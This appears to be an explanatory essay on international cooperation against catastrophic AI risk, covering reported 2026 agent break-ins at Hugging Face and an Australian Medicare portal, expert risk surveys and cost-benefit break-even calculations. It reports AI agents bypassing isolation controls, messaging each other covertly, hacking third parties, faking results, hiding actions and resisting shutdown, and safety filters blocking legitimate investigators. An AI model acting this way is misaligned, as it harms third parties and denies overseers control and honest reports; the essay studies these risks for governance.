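# Global governance of AI risk: the case for cooperation under uncertain risk estimates, and the routes to it

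## The risks at issue and what international governance means

International governance of AI means the rules, institutions and habits of cooperation through which states, and sometimes companies, try to manage advanced AI together. It doesn't require a world government. It can be as limited as two national cyber agencies warning each other about an attack, or as extensive as a treaty under which every major power stops training more capable systems. Most of the argument concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Some of it concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built superintelligence yet, but several companies are trying to.

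In this debate, catastrophic risk means the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control. Experts disagree widely about how large that chance is, but they agree more about the three main ways such harm could happen: misuse, loss of control and an extreme concentration of power.

### Three dangers that cross borders

Misuse is the most familiar risk. People could use AI to help design a pathogen, or to run cyberattacks that would once have needed a large expert team. Both harms can cross borders, since an infectious disease travels with its hosts and an attacker in one country can use a model from a second to break into a hospital in a third. On 22 June 2026 the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, issued a joint warning about AI-enabled cyberattacks.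 According to ASD's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026), a notice from the Australian Signals Directorate, AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a software flaw and its exploitation, so assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date within months. Borders matter even less once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone can then download and run the model, and no government can recall the copies.

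Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. The concern is mainly about agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own by running code, searching the web and using other software. An agent with an internet connection can reach a foreign server about as easily as a domestic one. A system that could copy itself onto stolen or rented computers might leave its developer's jurisdiction before anyone noticed.

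AI that works exactly as intended could still lead to an extreme concentration of power. A government, a company or a small group inside either might use it to gain military, economic or political control that nobody else could check. Rulers have always needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and engineers, and AI could make many of those people unnecessary. Countries with no AI industry also have a stake in this, because another state's overwhelming lead in weapons or production would directly affect their security. This risk also complicates the remedies for the other two, because an international body strong enough to shut down a dangerous project anywhere would itself hold a lot of power.

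### The break-ins of 2026

Until recently, loss of control appeared only in thought experiments and laboratory demonstrations. In the summer of 2026, several companies and governments had to deal with small, real cases of AI agents doing things nobody had told them to do.

The best documented case is the attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers around the world share AI models and datasets. Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*, summarised OpenAI's technical report on it for the Anadolu news agency. OpenAI was running several of its models with reduced safeguards to measure how well they could hack. The agents exploited flaws in OpenAI's research infrastructure and bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They also used an internal system for distributing software packages as a message board, exchanging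 technical information without human direction. Once online, they found publicly exposed Hugging Face credentials and combined them with weaknesses in the company's own systems. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of its production machines, gained full administrator rights on at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. According to OpenAI's first account, relayed in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the agents were seeking the solutions to a cybersecurity benchmark.

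Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) traces the entry point to a malicious dataset that ran code on the company's servers when it was processed. The intruders then collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend, leaving a log of more than 17,000 events. They reached a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with the public models, datasets or applications on its site, and its published software was clean. It was still checking whether the intruders had touched customer data. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data, products or services. It had noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July, six days after the attack ended. It told Hugging Face the next day and the public the day after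 that.

The Australian case, the earlier of the two, is a clearer example of harm that crosses a border, because Hugging Face, like OpenAI, is an American company. An internal OpenAI agent, again without the safeguards of the public models, had the task of researching medical spending. According to the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and texts that the government tabled in parliament, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and broke in at around four or five in the morning on 19 June (still 18 June in the United States). It made the server run commands through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings,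 obtained a list of files, and created a small test file.

OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted anything, or kept a way back in. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the evidence so far showed no broader compromise of the network, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), which calls the breach possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. The information the agent took has since become public, and it isn't clear whether the breach broke any Australian law, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026).

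In another incident, OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki, which OpenAI confirmed only after Reuters reported it (Fortune, 2026). By May 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, had already documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some of the agents had escaped their test environments, faked results or tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had all given METR access to their most capable internal models.

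These incidents were far from catastrophic, and they can't be used to estimate a probability of extinction. OpenAI stresses that the conditions of the Hugging Face test did not reflect its normal production environment. People could also stop the agents once they knew about them, which would not be possible after a loss of control. But detection and disclosure were slow. OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August, almost two months after it happened, following a retrospective search through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company told the Australian government another four weeks later. Much of the reassuring evidence also comes from OpenAI, whose agents did the damage. The incidents are good evidence that a leading developer can fail to contain its own systems, that the failure can affect a foreign government, and that this government may learn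 of it only when the developer chooses to disclose it.

### Who pays, and why one careless developer may be enough

In economics, an externality is a cost that an activity imposes on people outside it. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in outside forensic specialists because of a test it had no part in. Australia set up a taskforce and ran a rapid review. A developer deciding how much to spend on isolating its experiments will count the harm to itself, but it will count the harm to others only as far as law, customers or conscience make it.

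The same reasoning applies to states. The United States has about 4% of the world's population. If its government counted only American lives, it would count roughly one in twenty-five of the deaths from a catastrophe that struck all countries equally. That number might still be enormous enough to justify action, but the government would do less than the world as a whole would want.

Economists call safety from such a catastrophe a global public good, because no country can be excluded from it and one country's benefit doesn't reduce another's. States tend to underprovide such goods because each can hope to benefit from what the others provide. Clean air and a stable climate have the same problem. AI safety may have the further problem that contributions don't simply add up. Avoiding a tonne of carbon dioxide helps the climate equally whether Denmark or India does it, but a single AI failure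 in one country might be enough to cause a catastrophe, whatever precautions the others take.

A toy calculation shows how much difference this makes. Suppose that n developers each have some independent chance p of causing a worldwide catastrophe in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does so is

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that nine careful developers each pose a 0.1% risk and one careless developer poses a 5% risk. The total risk is about 5.9%. Making the nine careful developers perfectly safe would reduce it only to 5%, while bringing the careless one up to their standard would reduce it to about 1%. Economists call this a weakest-link problem, and it is the main reason an agreement among responsible parties may achieve little if it leaves somebody out.

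How well this formula describes real AI risk is open to dispute. It assumes that a single failure is sufficient, but the Hugging Face attack, though serious, stayed limited because the company detected it with its own AI tools and removed the intruders. If strong defences can usually contain a rogue system or a malicious user, the most capable defenders matter a lot and the least careful developer matters less. If one escape or one engineered pathogen can overwhelm every defence, the risk depends almost entirely on the least careful developer. Much of the disagreement about how inclusive an agreement must be comes from different views on whether defences can contain such failures.

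The weakest link can be a leading developer as well as an obscure company that cuts corners. In both the June and July cases it was a leading developer, working with internal systems that lacked the protections on its public products. Some developers' precautions can also hinder other people's defensive work. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models, the providers' safety filters blocked them because they couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, which they could run on their own machines. Hugging Face said explicitly that this was not an argument against safety measures. The episode does suggest that rules which bind only some developers need to provide for people responding to attacks.

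### What an agreement binds, and who can enforce it

"International agreement" covers instruments of very different strength. The table takes the reporting of agent break-ins as its example.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Who can enforce it | What it might contain on break-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The states that join it, under international law | The other parties, through protest, sanctions or loss of benefits; a court only where the parties have accepted one | A duty on each state to make its developers report break-ins abroad within a fixed time |
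| Political declaration | Nobody in law; the governments behind it make a political commitment | Nobody; a government that ignores it loses some credibility | A shared statement that prompt disclosure matters |
| Technical standard | Nobody by itself; companies adopt it by choice, or because a law or a customer requires it | Auditors and customers, and regulators once a law refers to it | A common definition of an incident, with a format and a deadline for reports |
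| Voluntary company pledge | The company that makes it, until it changes its mind | Mostly the company itself, under pressure from staff, investors and the press; sometimes a consumer-protection agency, if the pledge misled people | A promise to notify victims |

A higher row isn't always better, because a vague treaty can change less than a precise standard that large governments write into their purchasing rules. A treaty also binds states rather than companies, so it reaches a developer only when that developer's government passes and applies a law.

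For agent break-ins, the world is mostly on the bottom row. The company concerned decides whether to disclose one, as *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, an account of the Australian reforms in the Czech trade magazine Computertrends, points out. After the German wiki affair, OpenAI argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing incidents of unintended model behaviour. OpenAI and Anthropic have told Australia's parliament that they would welcome a law making reporting compulsory.

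Albanese announced in November 2026 that a new Australian regulator would enforce binding standards on every frontier AI company that wants to operate in the country. The standards would include security controls throughout development and rapid notice to the government when a model misbehaves. There will be fines, but the government hasn't yet said how large. This is national law rather than international governance, but it reaches abroad because foreign companies want Australian customers. The government can penalise a company or shut it out of the market, but it has little power over a developer that does no business in Australia.

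### Whether the world gains, whether each state gains, and whether an institution delivers

"Global AI governance" covers at least three propositions, though people often argue about it as if it were one. Someone can accept any one of them and reject the others.

One question is whether the world as a whole would be better off if states cooperated. For incident reporting, it very probably would be, because other agents can find a flaw that one agent has found, and victims can't repair flaws they don't know about.

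Even if compulsory reporting benefits the world as a whole, it may not benefit every state. A country that hosts few developers and many potential victims, like Australia, has much to gain from it and little to lose. A country that hosts the leading laboratories would take on most of the burden, and it might fear that reports would show rivals where its companies are weak. It could still benefit overall, since its own hospitals and ministries are targets too, but that would need separate evidence. Even states that would all gain from mutual restraint may keep racing, that is, developing AI faster and with less caution because a rival might get there first.

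An institution may also fail to deliver what its founders hoped for. In the Medicare case, OpenAI did eventually report the breach. Its email arrived on 10 September in an inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Nobody there noticed it for almost 36 hours. It took nine days for word to reach the Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the country's AI Safety Institute, which one would expect to hear first. Compulsory reporting would have brought the email forward by weeks, but it would not have made Services Australia notice it any faster.

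Separating the need for international governance from the merits of a particular institution prevents some bad arguments on both sides. If an international body is slow or captured by its members, that counts against that body, but the world may still need something to do its job. Evidence that AI could kill billions of people is a reason to want cooperation to work, but it isn't evidence that a given treaty would work.

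The answers also depend on how much cooperation is proposed. Mild proposals include METR's, which The Decoder described after the Hugging Face attack. Companies would log incidents systematically, and independent researchers would lead or review investigations of the worst ones, with access to the models and the training data. This would take staff time and require companies to give up some commercial secrecy. Shared safety tests, common security rules and limits on the computing power a developer may use to train a model would require more cooperation. The most demanding option is a halt to frontier development, which would forgo the medicines, discoveries and income growth that the halted systems would have brought, and would need inspections to catch cheats. A risk far too small to justify a halt could easily justify logging incidents, though someone who thinks the danger is extreme may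 reasonably consider logging far from enough.

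## Where estimates of catastrophic risk come from and how far they can be trusted

How much cooperation is worth having depends partly on the size of the risk, which nobody has measured. Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire from records of past fires. No comparable record exists for AI catastrophes, so every published figure comes from asking people what they think. Some figures are answers to a single question, and others are calculated by multiplying the answers to several. They range from zero to near certainty. Much of that spread is real disagreement, but some of it arises because people were answering different questions.

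### What AI researchers answer

The newest large survey, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026, but the researchers answered it in December 2024, well before the break-ins of 2026. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to people who had published at six leading AI venues. One question asked how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian financial outlet Portfolio. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high numbers. Among the 1,489 people who answered across three wordings of the question, 51% put the probability at 10% or more and 26% at 25% or more.

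*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the previous round, which surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. The 1,321 people who received the same question in that round gave a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Individual answers ranged from 0% to 100%.

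The mean rose by only about two points in fourteen months, so the doubling of the median to 10% does not show that researchers became twice as alarmed. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, and barely half of the later respondents gave an answer of 10% or higher. If two in every hundred had answered 5% instead, the median would have been below 10%.

Non-response is a bigger worry. Only about 10% of those invited replied in 2024, down from 15% the year before, a figure from AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. If people who fear AI are more likely to answer surveys about it, the results exaggerate the fear. In the implausible case that everyone who ignored the invitation would have answered zero, the mean would drop to about 2% and the median to zero. Grace and her colleagues tested for this kind of bias in 2023, but researchers can compare respondents with non-respondents only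 on things they know about both groups, which don't include fear of AI. The sample also probably contains too few people from the frontier companies, which publish less than they used to.

Survey answers also depend on how the question is worded. Respondents gave 2042 as the year by which machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than humans. When the question was about automating every occupation, the year was 2098. The two outcomes sound almost the same, and nobody is sure why the answers are 56 years apart. Answers about extinction could be just as sensitive to phrasing. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported the objection that framing a question around extinction promotes the idea of AI as an existential threat. In a separate study, more than 4,000 AI researchers were left to name their own main concern, and only 3%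 chose existential risk. That doesn't contradict the AI Impacts survey, because someone can think extinction has a 10% chance and still worry more about something else.

The answers on the pace of development are harder to reconcile with the headline figure. When asked which global pace would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% of the researchers chose a faster one and 34% a slower one. Some people who gave high probabilities may think that slowing down wouldn't help, or that the benefits are worth the risk. Others may not be very confident in their estimates.

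### What forecasters answer

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make and test predictions, runs a standing panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters". Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the round of 19 May to 10 June 2026, which closed just before the first of the summer's break-ins. The institute asked the panel how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years.

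Experts estimated the risk separately for two futures. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median estimate is 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI by 2030 matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks, the median estimates for the same years are 1%, 5% and 10%.

That last 10% matches the AI Impacts median by coincidence and does not confirm it. The institute's figure assumes rapid progress and excludes futures in which AI takes permanent control without killing many people. A forecaster who accepted both of the panel's figures for 2100, gave rapid progress a one-in-four chance and ignored any scenario between the panel's two would estimate the risk at 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%.

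The experts and superforecasters disagreed much less about smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Much of the dispute is about what would follow such an event. Some forecasters expected it to scare governments into adopting protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity.

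A low threshold for catastrophe can also make an estimate sound more alarming than it is. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on 272 people with at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to the field. It used the Delphi method, in which experts typically answer, see how the group answered, and then answer again. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reported the result as a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years unless governments and companies add safeguards. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, so a very costly cyberattack that killed nobody would qualify.

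The clearest evidence on whether argument can settle these disagreements comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. In it, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made forecasts, explained them and tried to change one another's minds. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI specialists and 0.38% among superforecasters. Months of debate, with prizes for persuasive reasoning, barely narrowed the gap.

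| Who answered | When | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no end date | 10% |
| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | October 2023 | The same | 5% |
| Experts, if progress is rapid (Forecasting Research Institute) | May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 10% |
| Experts, if progress is slow (Forecasting Research Institute) | May–June 2026 | The same | 2% |
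| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | The same, with no assumption about progress | 12% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | The same, with no assumption about progress | 2.1% |

The institute tried again in 2023 with a smaller group of 22, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical, who spent weeks reading and arguing. At the end, the worried half's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was still 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Misunderstanding can't explain much of a gap that remained after so much discussion. The two sides seem to start from different views about how the world usually responds to new dangers, and nothing they could show each other in a few weeks bore strongly on those views.

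The superforecasters' record is a limited reason to side with them, because they earned it mostly on questions that resolve within a year or two. Their record on AI is weaker. In the 2022 tournament they gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. It happened in July 2025. Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve, the superforecasters by more. This doesn't show that either group underestimated the danger, since an AI system can be very good at mathematics without harming anyone.

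### Individual estimates and multiplied steps

Most of the risk estimates reported in newspapers come from individuals. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* reports that he was giving his own view, not Anthropic's, and that he called the risk from present models low. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% without giving a time frame. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

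The period an estimate covers matters as much as the percentage. A 10% risk spread evenly over the years to 2100 is about 0.14% a year, while the same risk spread over ten years is about 1% a year. Hubinger's number therefore implies a far more urgent danger than the same number for the rest of the century. An estimate like Williams's, which assumes that governments do nothing, also can't be used to predict what will happen if they act.

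People inside the laboratories are worth listening to because they see models that outsiders don't, but those who speak publicly are not a random sample. Irving gave his estimate in a series of interviews by the nonprofit Palisade Research. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that the series' makers admit they worked through their own contacts and that safety staff are overrepresented. This kind of selection can shift estimates a lot. Before a Harvard event on AI risk began, the audience's mean estimate was 50.5%, about three times the mean in the 2023 researcher survey, though the wording of the question also differed slightly.

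*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the AI Impacts survey question to 241 models from 33 developers and reported an estimate of 10%. More reasoning barely changed the estimates but widened the models' uncertainty, mostly towards higher risk. These results shouldn't be counted as independent support for the surveys, because the models learn from human writing, which includes a great deal about those surveys.

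A more transparent method is to split the argument into steps. The best known attempt is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. He estimated the chance of each step by 2070, assuming that the earlier ones had already happened:

1. Building AI that plans strategically and has advanced abilities becomes feasible: 65%.
2. People have strong incentives to build it: 80%.
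3. Making it safe is much harder than making something that is unsafe but still attractive to use: 40%.
4. Some systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage: 65%.
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power: 40%.
6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

Multiplying Carlsmith's six probabilities (0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95) gives about 5%. He later raised his overall estimate to above 10%.

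An estimate built this way is still a judgement, but a critic can say which step is wrong. Small changes to the steps compound. If each of the first five figures were ten points higher, the product would be about 12%, and if each were ten points lower it would be under 2%. Nobody can defend choosing 40% over 50% for a step like the third. Critics who are more worried also complain that the method lowers the estimate, because people hesitate to call any single step nearly certain and because the list may leave out other routes to catastrophe.

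### What the scientific assessments conclude

Governments have also asked panels of scientists to review the evidence. More than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the International AI Safety Report 2026, which appeared in February. The report concluded that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control, although they were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. It noted that experts disagreed widely about how likely a loss of control was, and it gave no probability of its own.

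The United Nations has a separate panel of 40 scientists, which Bengio co-chairs. According to Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, the panel's preliminary report of July 2026 found no scientific guarantee that AI will remain under human control, and found that some systems had resisted attempts to shut them down. The UN's announcement of the report (United Nations, 2026) adds a warning that safeguards can't keep pace with AI's growing abilities.

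These findings are serious, but they can't settle a dispute between someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 30%, because both would agree that there is no guarantee. The panels provide evidence that the mechanism is real enough to study. They were probably cautious about numbers because their members could have agreed on so little.

### Whether the numbers mean anything

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor considered the grounds on which a government could trust a probability estimate. They argued that none of these grounds supports estimates of extinction risk from AI.

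One way to estimate catastrophic risk from AI is to count past cases, as insurers do. This requires a reference class, a set of earlier events similar enough to learn from, but humanity has never before built something more capable than itself. People have proposed substitutes, such as the extinction of less intelligent species, which suggests a high risk, or the record of new technologies, which suggests a low one, but we have no factual basis for choosing between them.

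A tested theory can also provide a risk estimate when there are no past cases to count. Astronomers can calculate the chance that a particular asteroid will hit the Earth because they understand gravity. Nobody has a comparably well-tested theory of how superintelligent systems would behave or how societies would respond to them.

That leaves personal judgement, which can still be useful if the person has a good record. But it takes many cases to check a record on rare events. Suppose one forecaster says 1% and another says 0.1%. Even if the first is right, there is a 37% chance that the event would not happen in 100 similar cases. Human extinction has no similar cases, and if it happened, nobody would be left to check the forecasts.

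Other critics go further. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also holds a doctorate in microbiology, pointed out in the same article that many practical steps lie between designing a deadly virus and making one that works. Xing's objection is more useful because evidence could strengthen or weaken it. People who share his view should become more worried if AI systems begin to run biological laboratories reliably, and people who disagree with him should become less worried if the systems keep failing at it.

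Some people who give estimates accept much of this. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, said a 10% chance of extinction within a decade was not unreasonable, but also said in the same interview that "Nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

The main reply is that a government can't avoid the question by refusing to put a number on it. Whether it halts developers or lets them carry on, it is acting on an implicit judgement about whether the risk is low enough to accept. Governments make choices like this about nuclear war, which also has no good reference class. Avoiding numbers can also hide disagreement. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quoted the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano as seeing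 "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. One reader might take that to mean 2% and another 40%, without either noticing that they disagree.

This reply shows that governments must act on some judgement about the risk, but its supporters sometimes want it to establish more. It doesn't make anyone's estimate of 10% more accurate, and a government may be able to choose measures that make sense across a wide range of probabilities without picking one. The sceptics' argument, in turn, counts against the superforecasters' 0.38% just as much as against Irving's 50%, so it doesn't support the belief that the risk is negligible.

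### The range that calculations can use

A reasonable range of probabilities to use in calculations about catastrophe this century is 0.1% to 50%. The low end is close to the sceptics' final estimate in the 2023 exercise, and the high end is Irving's estimate. Most medians from surveys and panels fall between about 1% and 10%, so results calculated within that band deserve the most attention. Some informed people give estimates outside even the wider range. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks extinction is the most likely outcome, and some surveyed researchers answered zero.

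This is a range of opinions about somewhat different outcomes, not a confidence interval from a measurement. The true risk could lie outside it, and there is no particular reason to think its midpoint is right. Surveying ten times as many researchers would measure the average opinion more precisely, but it wouldn't show whether that opinion is accurate.

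## How large a risk must be before cooperation is worth its cost

International agreements on AI take money and time, delay useful products and sometimes do harm, so it matters a great deal whether the risk of catastrophe is 0.1% or 10%. Some people who worry about AI think any non-trivial risk is enough to justify cooperation. Bengio came close to this view in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* when he wrote that a perfectly coordinated world could avoid every experiment with "a non-trivial risk of constructing uncontrolled AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches human experts at nearly any mental task). But he was describing perfect coordination, which, unlike real agreements, would cost nothing to negotiate or police.

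### The break-even rule

For the world as a whole, an agreement is worth its cost if

p × r × L > C + q × M

- p is the probability of catastrophe without the agreement.
- r is the share of that probability that the agreement removes.
- L is the loss if the catastrophe happens.
- C is the cost of the agreement, including the benefits people give up.
- q and M are the probability and size of any serious harm that the agreement itself causes.

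The left side is the expected loss that the agreement prevents. Dividing both sides by rL gives the break-even probability, above which the agreement is worth having:

p* = (C + qM) / (rL)

Only lasting reductions count towards r. A halt that delays a 10% risk from 2030 to 2040 does not reduce it unless people use the decade to make the technology safer.

Economists put a money value on L by looking at what people pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of death, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. US government agencies use values of about that size (Jones 2025, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*). Most people are much poorer than Americans, so $1 million is a more cautious illustrative world average. With 8.2 billion people alive, that makes L $8,200 trillion, or nearly seventy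 years of the world's current economic output.

This leaves out everyone who might be born later. Counting them could make L so large that almost any sacrifice by people alive today would look worthwhile. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, think democratic governments can't base policy on an argument that implies this. They also think governments don't need the argument, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

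### Three levels of cooperation

The costs and effects in this table are guesses, chosen to show how the sum works.

| Form of cooperation | Cost (C) | Share of risk removed (r) | Expected harm it causes (qM) | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | $10 billion | 1% | None | 0.012% |
| Common testing and inspection | $12 trillion | 10% | None | 1.5% |
| A long halt | $200 trillion | 50% | None | 4.9% |
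| A long halt with a 2% risk of lasting tyranny | $200 trillion | 50% | $82 trillion | 6.9% |

Testing and inspection would cost $12 trillion, or about 1% of world output each year for ten years. If a catastrophe were otherwise certain, removing a tenth of the risk would be worth a tenth of L, or $820 trillion. The agreement therefore breaks even when the probability of catastrophe without it is 12/820, or about 1.5%.

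The $200 trillion cost of a halt includes lost income and enforcement, but not any lives the halted systems might have saved. The last row assumes that enforcing a halt adds a 2% chance of permanent tyranny, and that this would be half as bad as everyone dying. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making laboratories more open about their work, and spreading power across more companies and countries.

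On these numbers, almost everyone who gives a nonzero estimate puts the risk high enough to justify incident reporting. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, whose median estimate for extinction was 0.38%, should support reporting but reject testing and inspection. An AI researcher who says 5% should support testing and inspection as well, and would be almost indifferent to a halt that had no harmful side effects. So the claim that "any non-trivial risk" justifies cooperation is roughly right for the cheapest forms of cooperation and wrong for the most expensive.

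The table compares each option with doing nothing, which makes the halt look better than it should. If states could have testing and inspection instead, a halt would remove another 40% of the risk, at an extra cost of $188 trillion plus the $82 trillion of expected harm. The halt is then better than testing and inspection only if the risk is above 8.2%. At a risk of 7.5%, a halt would be better than doing nothing, but testing and inspection would be better still.

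### Which inputs matter most

Here is how the 6.9% figure for a halt with a risk of tyranny changes when one input changes at a time.

| Change | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| No change | 6.9% |
| The halt removes 25% of the risk, not 50% | 13.8% |
| The halt removes 10% of the risk | 34% |
| The halt costs $400 trillion | 11.8% |
| The halt costs $100 trillion | 4.4% |
| The added risk of tyranny is 10%, not 2% | 14.9% |
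| Each life is worth $10 million | 2.5% |

The share of the risk removed, r, is usually the assumption most worth debating, because nobody has good evidence about its value and halving it doubles the break-even probability. If a halt removed less than about 3.4% of the risk, it would not be justified at this cost even if catastrophe were certain. The case for incident reporting is much less sensitive to r, since reporting could be a tenth as effective as assumed and still break even at a 0.12% probability of catastrophe.

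One reason to be careful about r is that AI could cause a catastrophe in several ways. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe five in *Against racing to AGI*: a takeover by AI systems, the misuse of obedient AI systems to dominate the world, a war that a state starts to stop a rival from getting AGI, a series of disruptions that wears society down until it collapses, and a gradual handover of control to AI under the pressure of competition. They argue that these dangers rest on different assumptions, so rejecting one gives little reason to reject the rest. The total risk is therefore larger than any one of them, and r is smaller for an agreement that deals with only one. If each has an independent 2% chance of happening, the chance of at least one is 9.6%, and an agreement that halves the risk of AI takeover but leaves the others unchanged removes only about a tenth of the total.

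Valuing each life at $10 million instead of $1 million reduces the break-even probability by less than a factor of ten. The money cost of a halt matters a tenth as much, but a lasting tyranny would harm the same people, so M grows along with L. If tyranny is half as bad as extinction and a halt removes half the risk, each percentage point of added tyranny risk (q) raises the break-even probability by one percentage point, whatever a life is worth. People who fear a world authority more than they fear AI can therefore reject a halt because of q alone, without disputing anyone's estimate of p.

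In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. Enforcing one might need a control apparatus strong enough to push the world towards totalitarianism, and accusations of cheating might start a conflict between states. These risks belong in qM. Other problems reduce r. Developers might move to less careful countries or to secret military projects, and chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances in a dangerous jump when it ends. Others add to C, such as a recession, or a temporary pause that becomes permanent because nobody can agree to lift it.

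Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely these possibilities are, and most of them apply to pauses rather than to cooperation in general. A shared format for incident reports, for example, could create useless paperwork but seems unlikely to lead to tyranny.

### Averaging estimates that disagree

Although estimates of p are far apart, governments can make a single yes-or-no decision of this form before the experts agree. The net benefit of an agreement, prL − C − qM, rises linearly with p, so only the average value of p matters.

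Suppose a government gives equal weight to an expert who puts the risk at 0.1% and another who puts it at 10%. The average is 5.05%, and the government should choose exactly as it would if everybody agreed on that figure. It should accept reporting, testing and inspection, and, by a very narrow margin, a harmless halt. It should reject a halt that carries a 2% risk of tyranny.

The average depends almost entirely on the higher estimate. It would fall only to 5% if the sceptical expert said zero instead of 0.1%, but it would roughly double if the worried expert said 20% instead of 10%. The weights matter just as much. A government that gave the worried expert a one-in-ten chance of being right would get an average of about 1.1%, too low to justify even testing and inspection. Averaging doesn't settle the dispute between the experts, but a government may find it easier to judge how likely the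 worried expert is to be right than to decide which expert is right.

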